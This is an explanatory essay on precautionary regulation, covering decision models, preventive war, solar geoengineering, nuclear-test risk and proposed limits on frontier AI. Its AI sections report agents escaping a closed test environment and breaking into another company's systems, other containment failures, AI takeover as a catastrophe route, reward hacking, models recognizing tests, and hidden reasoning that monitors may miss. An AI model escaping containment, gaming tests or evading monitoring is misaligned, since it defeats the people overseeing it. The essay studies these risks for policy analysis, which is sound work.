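Here p₀ is the probability that the product is harmless and p₁ the probability that it is harmful. Each cost is the additional cost over that of the right decision. A regulator should restrict the product if the evidence is more than R times as likely when the product is harmful as when it is harmless. For example, if R is 0.1, the regulator should restrict the product even if the evidence is five times as likely when the product is harmless, because the ratio is then 0.2, which is more than 0.1.

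When R is very small or very large, almost no test result would change the decision, so the regulator should act at once, restricting the product if R is very small and permitting it if R is very large. For values in between, the regulator should wait and monitor.

The thresholds depend on how well tests can tell harmful products from harmless ones. The model measures this as d′, the difference between the average results for the two kinds of product, in standard deviations. Kaivanto gives no universal thresholds, but in one illustration treats waiting as pointless if the evidence has at most about a 0.4% chance of changing the decision. With that tolerance, the model's equations give these values:

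| Quality of the evidence (d′) | Restrict at once if R is below | Permit at once if R is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no better than chance) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | about 1/4 | about 4 |
| 1 | about 1/23 | about 23 |
| 2 | about 1/1,500 | about 1,500 |

Better evidence widens the range of cases in which it makes sense to wait. If tests are worthless, the regulator should act on the expected costs alone. Kaivanto suggests this is why declining trust in science divides people. Those who believe no study have only their own view of the costs to rely on, so some want to shut AI development down and others want to remove all restrictions.

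The model can also include countervailing risks. To use invented figures, suppose an AI tool for reading medical scans has a 10% chance of being harmful, and d′ is 1. Wrongly permitting it would cost $5 billion, and wrongly restricting it would cost $20 million. R is then (0.9 × 20) ÷ (0.1 × 5,000), or 0.036, which is below 1/23, so the regulator should restrict the tool at once. Now suppose a restriction would also make hospitals use a less accurate tool, which would cost $10 million whether or not the new one is harmful. This raises the cost of wrongly restricting the tool to $30 million and lowers the additional cost of wrongly permitting it to $4.99 billion. R rises to about 0.054, which is above 1/23, so the regulator should wait.

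While it waits, a regulator can allow limited use of the tool instead of letting it be sold everywhere or banning it. Kaivanto recommends *regulatory sandboxes*, in which companies try out a product briefly and on a small scale under a regulator's supervision. In 2024 Britain's medicines regulator opened one, called AI Airlock, for medical devices that use AI. A small trial limits the damage if the product is harmful, which keeps R from being very small. The regulator also learns more about how bad each mistake would be. The trial raises R only if it reduces the possible harm by more than it reduces the benefit, which seems likely for a tool that could injure many patients before anyone noticed.

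Different restrictions have different costs, so the regulator has to calculate R for each one. If several qualify for immediate use, Kaivanto would choose the one with the greatest net benefit.

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, are hard to fit into this scheme. A tool for reading scans has a known use, but people can use a general model for almost anything, including crime, and can combine it with other software. Some models also run on a user's own computer and spread easily across borders. Kaivanto concludes that nobody can credibly list the costs of wrongly permitting or restricting such a model, so sandboxes suit particular applications better than the models themselves. This is a fair objection to calculating R exactly, but a regulator might still be able to judge whether one expected cost is hundreds of times the other, which would be enough to decide when d′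 = 1.

Even when it is clear how bad each kind of mistake would be, the decision may require more evidence than anyone has. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many safety tests a model would have to pass before release, assuming that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and that the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe. If an unsafe model would cause harm once in 100 uses, the developer needs at least 915 tests without a failure, which is feasible. If it would cause harm once in 10,000 uses, the developer needs 92,097, which is beyond current practice. Developers therefore cannot easily rule out rare failures by testing, and these may be the most important failures if each could be disastrous.

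### What each rule requires a regulator to know

Kaivanto's method requires at least rough probabilities. The other rules require less information about probability but more about how bad the outcomes are or how far a harm could spread. Whichever method it uses, the regulator needs the same information about the restriction as about the technology.

| Rule | What the decision-maker has to know |
|---|---|
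| Best worst case (Gardiner) | The worst realistic outcome of each option, and whether the least bad of these is acceptable |
| Least regret (Chisholm and Clarke) | A numerical value for every outcome |
| Consistency and efficiency (Steel) | How strong the evidence is for the threats on each side, and what each consistent precaution costs |
| Avoiding ruin (Taleb and colleagues) | Whether a harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible |
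| Comparing the two mistakes (Kaivanto) | The probability of harm, the cost of each mistake, and how informative the tests are |

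## When both risks are catastrophes

American regulators could fix their airbag rules because they could count the deaths. A government may get no second chance with a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of harm on a global scale. Such a risk is existential if it could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argues that governments neglect rare catastrophes and should sometimes act early against them, but that careless precautions could cause other catastrophes.

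### Why governments neglect rare catastrophes

The title refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource, such as a fishery, each take too much. Societies have often solved that problem after seeing the damage. An "uncommons" risk is so rare that nobody has seen the damage, and Wiener gives three main reasons for its neglect:

- *Unavailability:* people judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example, and for an unprecedented catastrophe they can think of none.
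- *Mass numbing:* concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, and may even shrink as the number rises.
- *Underdeterrence:* lawsuits and elections do little to restrain people who create such risks. A company cannot pay for damage worth more than everything it owns, and a global catastrophe might leave no court to sue it in.

The public often worries more than experts do about familiar hazards. Wiener thinks the reverse is true of rare catastrophes, so a government that responds only to public concern will do too little about them.

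Wiener thinks the best argument for early precaution against such risks is that societies cannot learn from experience with them, because the first failure could leave no chance to correct it. Uncertainty is a weaker argument, since an agency that is unsure about a food dye can allow it, watch for illness and withdraw it.

This case for precaution is narrower than the Rio Declaration's and more useful, because it requires a regulator to ask whether there would be another chance. The answer is often a matter of degree, since people can also learn from near misses, small trials and similar events in nature. But the argument applies equally to a precaution that could cause a catastrophe, so it is a reason to analyze both dangers before acting and does not show which is worse.

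### Preventive war as a precaution

In September 2002, a year after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Bush administration published a new National Security Strategy. Stern and Wiener (2006) argue in *Precaution Against Terrorism* that it applied the precautionary principle to terrorism. During the Cold War the United States had relied on deterrence, the threat of retaliation. But terrorists who are willing to die and have no territory to defend are hard to deter, and the administration feared that a hostile state might give them nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The strategy therefore called for striking first, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

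Lawyers distinguish a preemptive war, against an enemy about to attack, from a preventive war, against a threat that may never arise. A country that claims self-defense must ordinarily show that an attack has happened or is imminent. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the American and British governments instead argued that Saddam Hussein had to prove he had no weapons of mass destruction. Strong versions of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof in the same way.

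The arguments for the two kinds of precaution were also similar. George W. Bush said that waiting for threats to fully materialize would mean waiting too long. The same year, Margot Wallström, the European Union's environment commissioner, said that people who smell smoke don't wait for the house to burn down. Stern and Wiener expected their comparison to make everyone uncomfortable, because the right tended to favor precaution in war and oppose it in environmental policy, while the left did the opposite.

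A government that tries harder to avoid a surprise attack will generally run a greater risk of starting a needless war. In Iraq, inspectors found no stockpiles of the weapons the war was supposed to eliminate, and more than 100,000 civilians died in the violence that followed the invasion.

Stern and Wiener identify dangers besides the deaths in a needless war. Precautions against terrorism tend to be large and expensive, which leaves less money for other protection. Terrorists, unlike chemicals, also change their plans to get around each new measure. A war can also create new enemies. In 2006 American intelligence agencies judged that the conflict in Iraq had become a "cause célèbre" for jihadists. North Korea has cited Iraq's fate as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons.

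Suppose that a war to prevent an attack would kill 150,000 people and that the attack would kill 500,000. The war would save lives on average only if it lowered the probability of the attack by more than 30 percentage points. If it also raised the probability of another attack of the same size by 5 points, it would have to lower the probability of the first by more than 35 points. The decision therefore depends on how much the war would change these probabilities, as well as on how bad the worst case would be.

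The White House already reviewed the costs and benefits of major health and environmental rules, but Stern and Wiener found no comparable review of counterterrorism measures. They proposed that experts in a White House office conduct one, with similar bodies in other governments or at the UN Security Council. The experts would examine all the important risks that a measure might lower or raise.

Such a review might not have stopped the invasion of Iraq. The reviewers would have relied on the same faulty intelligence about weapons, and a president could have overruled them. But the reviewers could have demanded estimates of the deaths, the cost of an occupation and the effect on terrorist recruitment, much of which could have been estimated without knowing what weapons Iraq had.

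### Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet

*Solar radiation modification* means deliberately reflecting more sunlight into space to cool the Earth. In the most studied method, aircraft would release reflective particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. The volcano Pinatubo did something similar in 1991, putting about 20 million tons of sulfur dioxide there and cooling the planet by 0.3°C to 0.5°C over the next two years. Ships could also spray sea salt to brighten clouds, as the sulfur in their exhaust did before the 2020 limit on sulfur in fuel.

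Someone who focuses on climate change might regard using solar radiation modification as the cautious choice, while someone who focuses on the technology's own risks would want to ban it. *Solar Radiation Modification* (Felgenhauer, Bala and colleagues, 2022), a report that Wiener co-wrote, calls this "dueling precautions". It compares the total risk in a world that uses the technology with the total risk in a world that does not, taking into account each world's efforts to cut emissions and adapt.

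*Practical Paths to Risk-Risk Analysis of Solar Radiation Modification* (2025) divides the method into four steps:

1. Specify the action, including how much cooling it would produce and by what means.
2. List its important benefits and harms.
3. Estimate how likely and how large each would be, when it would happen and whom it would affect.
4. Compare the total risk with that of the alternatives.

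The benefits could include fewer extremes of heat and rain, slower ice melt, and a lower chance of passing a tipping point, beyond which a change such as the loss of an ice sheet becomes irreversible. Particles in the stratosphere could work within a few years and might cost only a few billion dollars a year. But they would do almost nothing about the carbon dioxide that is making the oceans more acidic.

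The particles could also delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by 25 to 50 years, increase acid rain in remote regions and shift the monsoons. Felgenhauer and colleagues consider changes in regional rainfall and other unintended climate changes among the most serious risks because they are fairly likely and could be very harmful.

The political risks are harder to estimate. Each country is tempted to leave expensive emissions cuts to others, but if cooling the planet were cheap, one country could do it without the others' consent. Governments might then fight over the right temperature, or blame each other for droughts. They might also make less effort to cut emissions. Felgenhauer and colleagues cite a survey of ten studies that did not find this effect, but nobody has yet observed governments that have the technology.

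The cooling could also stop suddenly. Because the particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, someone would have to keep replacing them. If the replacement stopped while greenhouse gas levels were still high, much of the warming that the particles had prevented would occur within a few years. This is called *termination shock*, and its severity depends on how much warming the particles had been offsetting.

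Felgenhauer and colleagues describe three possible policies. In the first, countries cut emissions sharply and use a little cooling to limit the temporary peak in temperature. In the second, they cut emissions moderately and use cooling to halve the further warming. In the third, they cut emissions very little and use more cooling every decade to hold warming at 1.5°C. The UN's climate panel estimates that, without the cooling, emissions in the third case would cause about 4.4°C of warming by the end of the century, so by then the particles would be offsetting nearly 3°C.

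The 2022 report cites researchers who consider the risk of termination shock very low, because countries could keep spare equipment and quickly resume. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, describes a case in which this might fail. A war or pandemic could prevent people from replacing the particles, even with spare equipment, and the rapid warming would then hit a population already in trouble. Baum thinks this "double catastrophe" could cause human extinction.

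### How much cooling would minimize the total risk

Felgenhauer and colleagues suggest that a low or intermediate amount of cooling, combined with deep emissions cuts, might minimize total risk. They expect each increase in cooling to reduce climate risk by less than the last, while most side effects grow. Past some point, using slightly less cooling would therefore reduce the side effects with almost no loss of protection.

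This shows that the best amount is less than the amount that would minimize climate risk alone, but the best amount could still be zero. The answer depends on how the side effects grow, which the report leaves open. These invented scores illustrate two possibilities:

| Amount of cooling | Climate risk | Side effects, if they grow faster with more use | Total | Side effects, if most begin with any use | Total |
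|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Low | 60 | 10 | 70 | 50 | 110 |
| Medium | 40 | 25 | 65 | 65 | 105 |
| High | 30 | 50 | 80 | 75 | 105 |

If the main side effect is acid rain, the first pattern seems more likely. If it is conflict between nuclear powers over who controls the temperature, even a little cooling might bring most of the danger, as in the second pattern. The case for limited use is therefore weaker if the political risks are larger than the physical ones.

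The 2022 report is also more optimistic about managing the technology than about managing emissions. It relies on good governance to reduce the risks of conflict and sudden termination, although governments have struggled for decades to cooperate on climate change. None of its three policies covers the case where countries cut emissions less because they expect to use the technology, and then find that it doesn't work. Sanderson, Baur and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust assessment of Solar Radiation Modification risks and uncertainties must include shocks* that studies need to include such societal reactions as well as shocks.

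A different method might avoid some of the side effects. Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk (2025), in *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification*, consider a giant sunshade about a million miles from Earth. It would not damage the ozone layer or cause acid rain, but countries might race to occupy the best position for it, and a broken sunshade would take longer to replace than particles. The sunshade is therefore not clearly risk-superior.

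Wiener and Felgenhauer (2024), in *The Evolving International Climate Change Regime*, propose regular international assessments and a public system for monitoring attempts to cool the planet. They do not recommend using any cooling method now, but they want the monitoring in place before anyone does, so that it could reveal a country acting alone and help identify who caused any harm. Both supporters and opponents would benefit from this information, although official attention to the technology could make governments less eager to cut emissions.

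### Baum's dilemma and the first nuclear test

Baum uses the term *great downside dilemma* for a decision about whether to use a technology that could greatly improve human life but could also fail so badly that civilization might not survive. Baum compares this to an offer of a million dollars to play Russian roulette. Most people would refuse, but someone who was dying and could not afford treatment might accept.

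The decision therefore depends partly on how bad life would be without the technology. With solar radiation modification, the alternative is unchecked warming, which could make parts of the world so hot and humid that sweating would no longer cool people, and those without air conditioning would die. Baum's other modern example is artificial general intelligence.

The United States faced such a choice before the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Three years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had suggested that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn the entire atmosphere. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, calculated that the hot gas would lose energy faster than the reaction could produce it, so the reaction would die out. The project's leaders accepted his conclusion and went ahead, and the public had no say because the work was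 secret.

Germany had already surrendered, and American leaders hoped that the bomb would make Japan surrender without an invasion. Arthur Compton, who had directed part of the project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the world had been above about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive, that chance amounts to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, probably far fewer than an invasion would have killed. But this figure leaves out everyone who would never have been born. Bethe denied that there had been any chance of destroying the world.

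Baum quotes the end of a report in which physicists on the project found ignition very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The report drew on arguments from before the test, but it is dated August 1946, so the quoted sentence cannot have influenced the decision.

Even a calculation that looks correct may be wrong, and that possibility adds to the risk. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious error, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Weapon designers made a serious error in 1954, when they overlooked a reaction in one ingredient of a hydrogen bomb and it yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so.

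The results of some gambles take much longer to learn than those of the nuclear test. In 1974 astronomers at the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico sent a radio message towards stars 25,000 light-years away, without knowing whether anyone who received it would be friendly. If this was a mistake, a reply revealing it would take about 50,000 years to arrive.

### Analyzing a catastrophe without a known probability

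An agency may have to decide how to handle a catastrophic risk before anyone can estimate its probability. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022), a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends that American agencies start with ordinary cost-benefit analysis and add a detailed written argument. It proposes adding this advice to Circular A-4, the White House guidance on analyzing rules, and having agencies report each year on the catastrophic risks in their field, with expert estimates and plans for reducing them.

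Phillips-Robins rejects the idea that some probabilities are too uncertain to use, because every decision implies a judgment about them. Suppose a rule would cost $6 billion and might prevent human extinction, which the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner valued as a loss of at least $600 trillion. An agency that rejects the rule because of its cost is acting as if the rule would lower the chance of extinction by less than one in 100,000. This is only an upper limit, and it does not prove that the agency knows the probability, but the agency can ask experts whether the true reduction is below that limit.

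Phillips-Robins also rejects maximin, which cannot guide pandemic policy because no policy can rule out a terrible pandemic. Research on dangerous viruses, for example, might cause the next pandemic or help stop it.

An agency can still compare two catastrophic risks by their probabilities if the catastrophes would be equally bad. Suppose a ban on research with dangerous pathogens would lower the chance of a pandemic from a laboratory leak by 2 in 1,000 but raise the chance of an equally deadly natural pandemic by 3 in 1,000. The ban would increase expected deaths, whether either pandemic killed 10 million people or a billion.

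The agency may also be able to rank two policies without knowing how dangerous either one is. Felgenhauer and colleagues point out that the same unknown factor often affects both policies. For example, if nobody knows how deadly a new virus is, but one policy would lead to half as many infections as another in the same population, that policy is better at any death rate.

Averages can mislead when a distribution has a "fat tail", meaning that extreme outcomes are more likely than under a bell curve. Phillips-Robins gives the example of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Scientists put the chance of more than 5°C of warming at about 5%. Under a bell curve, there would be little chance of more than about 6°C, but with a fat tail the chance of more than 10°C could be above 1%. An analysis limited to the likely range would miss most of the danger.

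The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under some standard assumptions, the expected loss becomes infinite if the probability distribution of losses has a fat enough tail. This implies that society should spend almost everything it has on prevention. Phillips-Robins answers that even extinction is a finite loss. But the agency's conclusion then depends heavily on the value it assigns to extinction, so it should show how the conclusion changes with that value.

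A very large loss can also make a far-fetched danger dominate the analysis. Some scientists suggested that particle accelerators had a tiny chance of creating a kind of matter that would destroy the Earth. If the loss is large enough, almost any probability above zero would justify banning the machines. Phillips-Robins replies that agencies should be more skeptical of extraordinary claims, so the probability they assign may fall faster than the claimed loss rises.

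The written argument therefore has to cover how the catastrophe would happen and what evidence supports it. For the accelerators, physicists could point out that very high-energy cosmic rays had been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

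## What a restriction on AI would lower and what it would raise

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does nearly all mental work at least as well as people, is Baum's other modern example of a great downside dilemma. Restricting AGI raises a problem that the first nuclear test did not, because the companies that build AI, and sometimes the AI systems themselves, can respond to a rule.

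*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (Wiener and Rowell, 2026) lists four features that emerging technologies often share. Regulators know little at first, the technology keeps changing, the best and worst outcomes can be extreme, and regulation can provoke reactions. The paper calls the dangers from such reactions "reactive" risks. For example, a company might circumvent a rule, or the rule might cause a political backlash.

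An AI system can also get around a barrier without anyone telling it to. In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was running them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute also disclosed serious containment failures around then.

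Wiener and Rowell recommend adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, with scenario planning for extreme outcomes. Where they expect reactions, they want regulators to try to prevent the harm but also prepare to live with some of it. A government that limits AI models capable of hacking should therefore also make its computers harder to hack, because some attackers will get such a model anyway.

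A regulator who plans to learn and adjust still has to start early enough. *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, a law review article, argues that American agencies delay rules for new technologies while they gather information, and that the industry meanwhile gains the political power to resist regulation.

### Five kinds of restriction

Proposals to restrict AI differ in which step they stop, from training a model to using a finished one.

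| Kind of restriction | What a developer may not do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Development pause | Train or modify the most advanced models | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| Capability limit | Exceed an agreed level of ability or rate of progress | OpenAI's proposed limits, SAFE AI Act |
| Approval before release | Release a model that nobody has cleared | MONITOR Act |
| Restricted access | Offer a model to everyone | Anthropic's first trials of its Mythos model |
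| Limit on dangerous uses | Help users with certain tasks, such as making a pathogen | Filters that block such requests |

None of these bills is law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is in committee in both houses, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). It covers systems whose training takes at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Read literally, this ban would also stop a company from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous flaw. An exemption for repairs would avoid that countervailing risk.

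*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other bills as they stood on December 4. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let officials limit how fast a company's models gain abilities. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

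Bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of the current Congress on January 3, 2027. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that divided government will make the passage of any law uncertain. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models, but Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

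On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers voluntarily agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (Reuters, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. But the proposal does not specify the milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

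### Which dangers each restriction would reduce

The main target risks are that people lose control of an AI system, that someone uses one to make a biological or other weapon, and that attackers use one to break into computers. The evidence for all three has grown since 2025, but most of it concerns what AI can do rather than the damage it has done. The containment failures of 2026 are direct evidence about loss of control. Still, no disclosed incident had killed many people or caused more than $1 billion in damage by early November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

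In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% on a test of practical problems in virology, while expert virologists averaged 22%. The test covers only part of the danger, because growing a virus also takes equipment and manual skill. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude models in cyberattacks on about 30 organizations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded.

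Approval before release would mainly reduce misuse by customers. It would do less to prevent loss of control, because a company can run a powerful model internally for months before selling it. The SAFE AI Act would therefore have officials test models before companies use them internally. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Unlike a rule on internal use, filters on dangerous requests restrain customers, but they do little about a system that acts against its developer's wishes.

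### Slower progress in medicine

Opponents of a pause often point to the lives that AI could save, and AI already provides some of this benefit. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, published in 2025, doctors who used AI to help read mammograms found 29% more breast cancers and had 44% fewer images to read. The same year, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used AI to design two new antibiotics that worked in mice, one against gonorrhea and one against a drug-resistant staph infection.

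These examples provide little evidence about what would be lost by restricting the most advanced general models, because the researchers used specialized systems. Even Evo 2, a large DNA model from 2025, took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a fifth of the threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. A pause at that threshold would still allow such work unless officials lowered the threshold, which the bill lets them adjust every year.

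General models help with medical research too. In February 2025 Google reported that a system built on its Gemini model had proposed an explanation for how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria. Researchers in London had spent about a decade reaching the same explanation and had not yet published it, although their earlier papers contained hints. A pause would delay such help. But if a new model came six months late, treatments that nobody could find without it would be delayed by at most about six months, and scientists could keep using existing models.

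The loss would be greatest if a pandemic began during a long pause and only a more advanced model could have produced a vaccine in time. Steve Clarke's objection to stopping AI research rests on a case like this. Such a case is possible, but an analyst would have to estimate how much sooner the advanced model would produce a vaccine than existing models, and how likely the same model would be to help someone start a pandemic.

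### Weaker defenses against cyberattack

The harm to computer security would be more immediate, because the ability to find software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. In August 2025, the US defense research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for AI systems that repair software. The entrants found 54 flaws planted by the organizers and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws, at an average cost of about $150 per task. A rule that kept such systems from everyone would leave those real flaws in place for any attacker who found them another way.

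Releasing a new model to everyone on the same day helps attackers more than defenders. A defender who learns of a flaw has to write a fix and get millions of users to install it, while an attacker needs only one computer without the fix. So the order in which the two groups get a model matters as much as whether anyone gets it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and that defenders with early access repair 10% of the remaining flaws each week. They would repair about 720 flaws in the first 12 weeks of delay and about 200 in the next 12, leaving about 80, so most of the benefit comes early. The head start also ends when another developer produces an equally good model.

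AI may also reveal weaknesses that take a long time to fix. Hashim and colleagues report that the US National Security Agency called in late 2026 for "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Restricting AI before such a discovery could allow more time for the upgrade, but only if someone started the work. Restricting the models after the discovery would also slow the people replacing the old systems.

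### Whether development would move to China

If one country restricts its AI companies, less careful companies elsewhere may take the lead. The usual worry is about China, whose companies also publish many of their models for anyone to download. Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and no government can recall it. Amodei argues that a complete pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

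ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* finds less support for the worry that an American slowdown would let China catch up than its popularity suggests. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, and would trail by 13 or 14 if Chinese companies could not learn from American work. Much of that learning is *distillation*, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. If American companies held back new models for six more months, Chinese companies would also have to wait six more months to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change.

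A limit on computing power would reduce the American lead more. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the leading American companies have 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. American companies would lose about three months of their seven-month lead if they gave up half their computing power, and nearly all of it if they gave up three quarters. This calculation ignores that slower American progress would give Chinese companies less to copy.

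Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards against copying cut the data others harvest from its models by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, Chinese companies will depend less on each new American release, so delaying releases will slow them less. ChinaTalk doubts that the safeguards will hold, partly because a coding model's actions remain visible to its users even when its reasoning is hidden.

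Even good estimates may not settle the matter. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would make a slowdown acceptable and got no clear answer. Someone who believes no lead is large enough will oppose every restriction, however large the measured lead. Anyone who claims that development will move abroad should therefore give a number that would prove the claim wrong.

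### Racing as a countervailing risk

The best argument for speed starts from the belief that the first country to build AGI could dominate all the others. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents this argument as a game before criticizing it. Two countries each choose whether to race. If neither races, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, although both would score higher if neither raced than if both did.

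Supporters of racing add that it would bring useful AI sooner. They also argue that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and later to help with the research, so a slowdown would delay safety work too. If they are right, almost any capability limit would carry this countervailing risk.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that racing endangers the winner as well. They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something equally bad:

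- AI systems with the wrong goals take power.
- A person or group uses AGI to dominate the world.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from building AGI first.
- Rapid changes weaken one institution after another until society collapses.
- People gradually hand control to AI systems that each do what their users want.

These dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. If each had a 2% chance of happening and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10%.

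Such dangers change the points in the game. Suppose they reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, and of both racing from 2 to 1. Each country then does best by doing whatever the other does. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against a rival who is certain to race. But they think no rival is certain to, and that a country can make a race less likely through cooperation and carefully designed deterrence.

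Their case depends on how large these dangers are for the winner, which nobody has measured. It still shows that a country cannot treat racing as the safe default, because rejecting a restriction may make its rivals speed up.

### Limits that distort research

A rule may also change how companies build AI. They first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gets a reward for success. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki's proposal on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measurements but pointed out that pretraining loss, which is equivalent to perplexity, does not depend on reinforcement learning.

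OpenAI's own models illustrate the problem. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures that Kaplan used, with ability measured on Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

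A rule barring models with a loss below 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan argues that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which could make AI less safe. A model rewarded for passing a flawed test may learn to trick the test instead of doing the task. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan cites automated tests for misaligned behavior on which the small model Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, the larger Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Lower scores are better.

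This is weak evidence for the size of the effect. The scores cover only a few models, all from one company, and none of them shows what a company would do under a limit. Kaplan also warns that newer models more often recognize when they are being tested, which could make them look better than they are. Companies were already relying heavily on reinforcement learning without a limit, so only the additional reinforcement learning that a limit caused would count against the limit. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers from OpenAI's figures that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining.

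Kaplan acknowledges that larger pretrained models can do more reasoning internally without writing it down, so people who monitor a model by reading its written reasoning may miss more. A limit on pretraining could therefore keep models easier to monitor while giving them worse habits. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

Pachocki's wording also allows for "other measurements", so Kaplan's objection applies fully only to a limit that uses perplexity alone. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think even this simple limit would probably be worth having for the time gained, despite two problems. They concede that a company could cheat, for example with a model that never produced the letter Z. Such a model would have infinite perplexity, and so appear hopeless, but could still be extremely capable. They also expect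 companies to keep discovering better training methods, which may go unused at first. Progress could then jump if someone stole these methods or the limit ended, so they would like the limit to cover such discoveries too.

Kaplan would combine several measures: an index of ability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside each company would check them. A company would find it harder to cheat on all the measures than on one, but regulators would have to decide what to do when the measures conflicted.

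Limits on computing power have a similar weakness. According to Faisal, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a rule with a threshold of 10²⁶, like the one in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, could miss some of the most capable models. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends using such technical stand-ins sparingly and aiming rules at how people use AI and at its effects. That advice works better for misuse than for loss of control, which can begin before a model has any customers.

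### Acting before the evidence is complete

*Rules for Robots*, by James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, makes the economic case against hasty restrictions. Broughel wrote in 2023 that proposals to license AI lacked evidence both that the problem existed and that the solution would work. He wants officials to judge each use of AI separately, since a good rule for self-driving cars would make no sense for military drones. He also warns against "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss overrides every other consideration.

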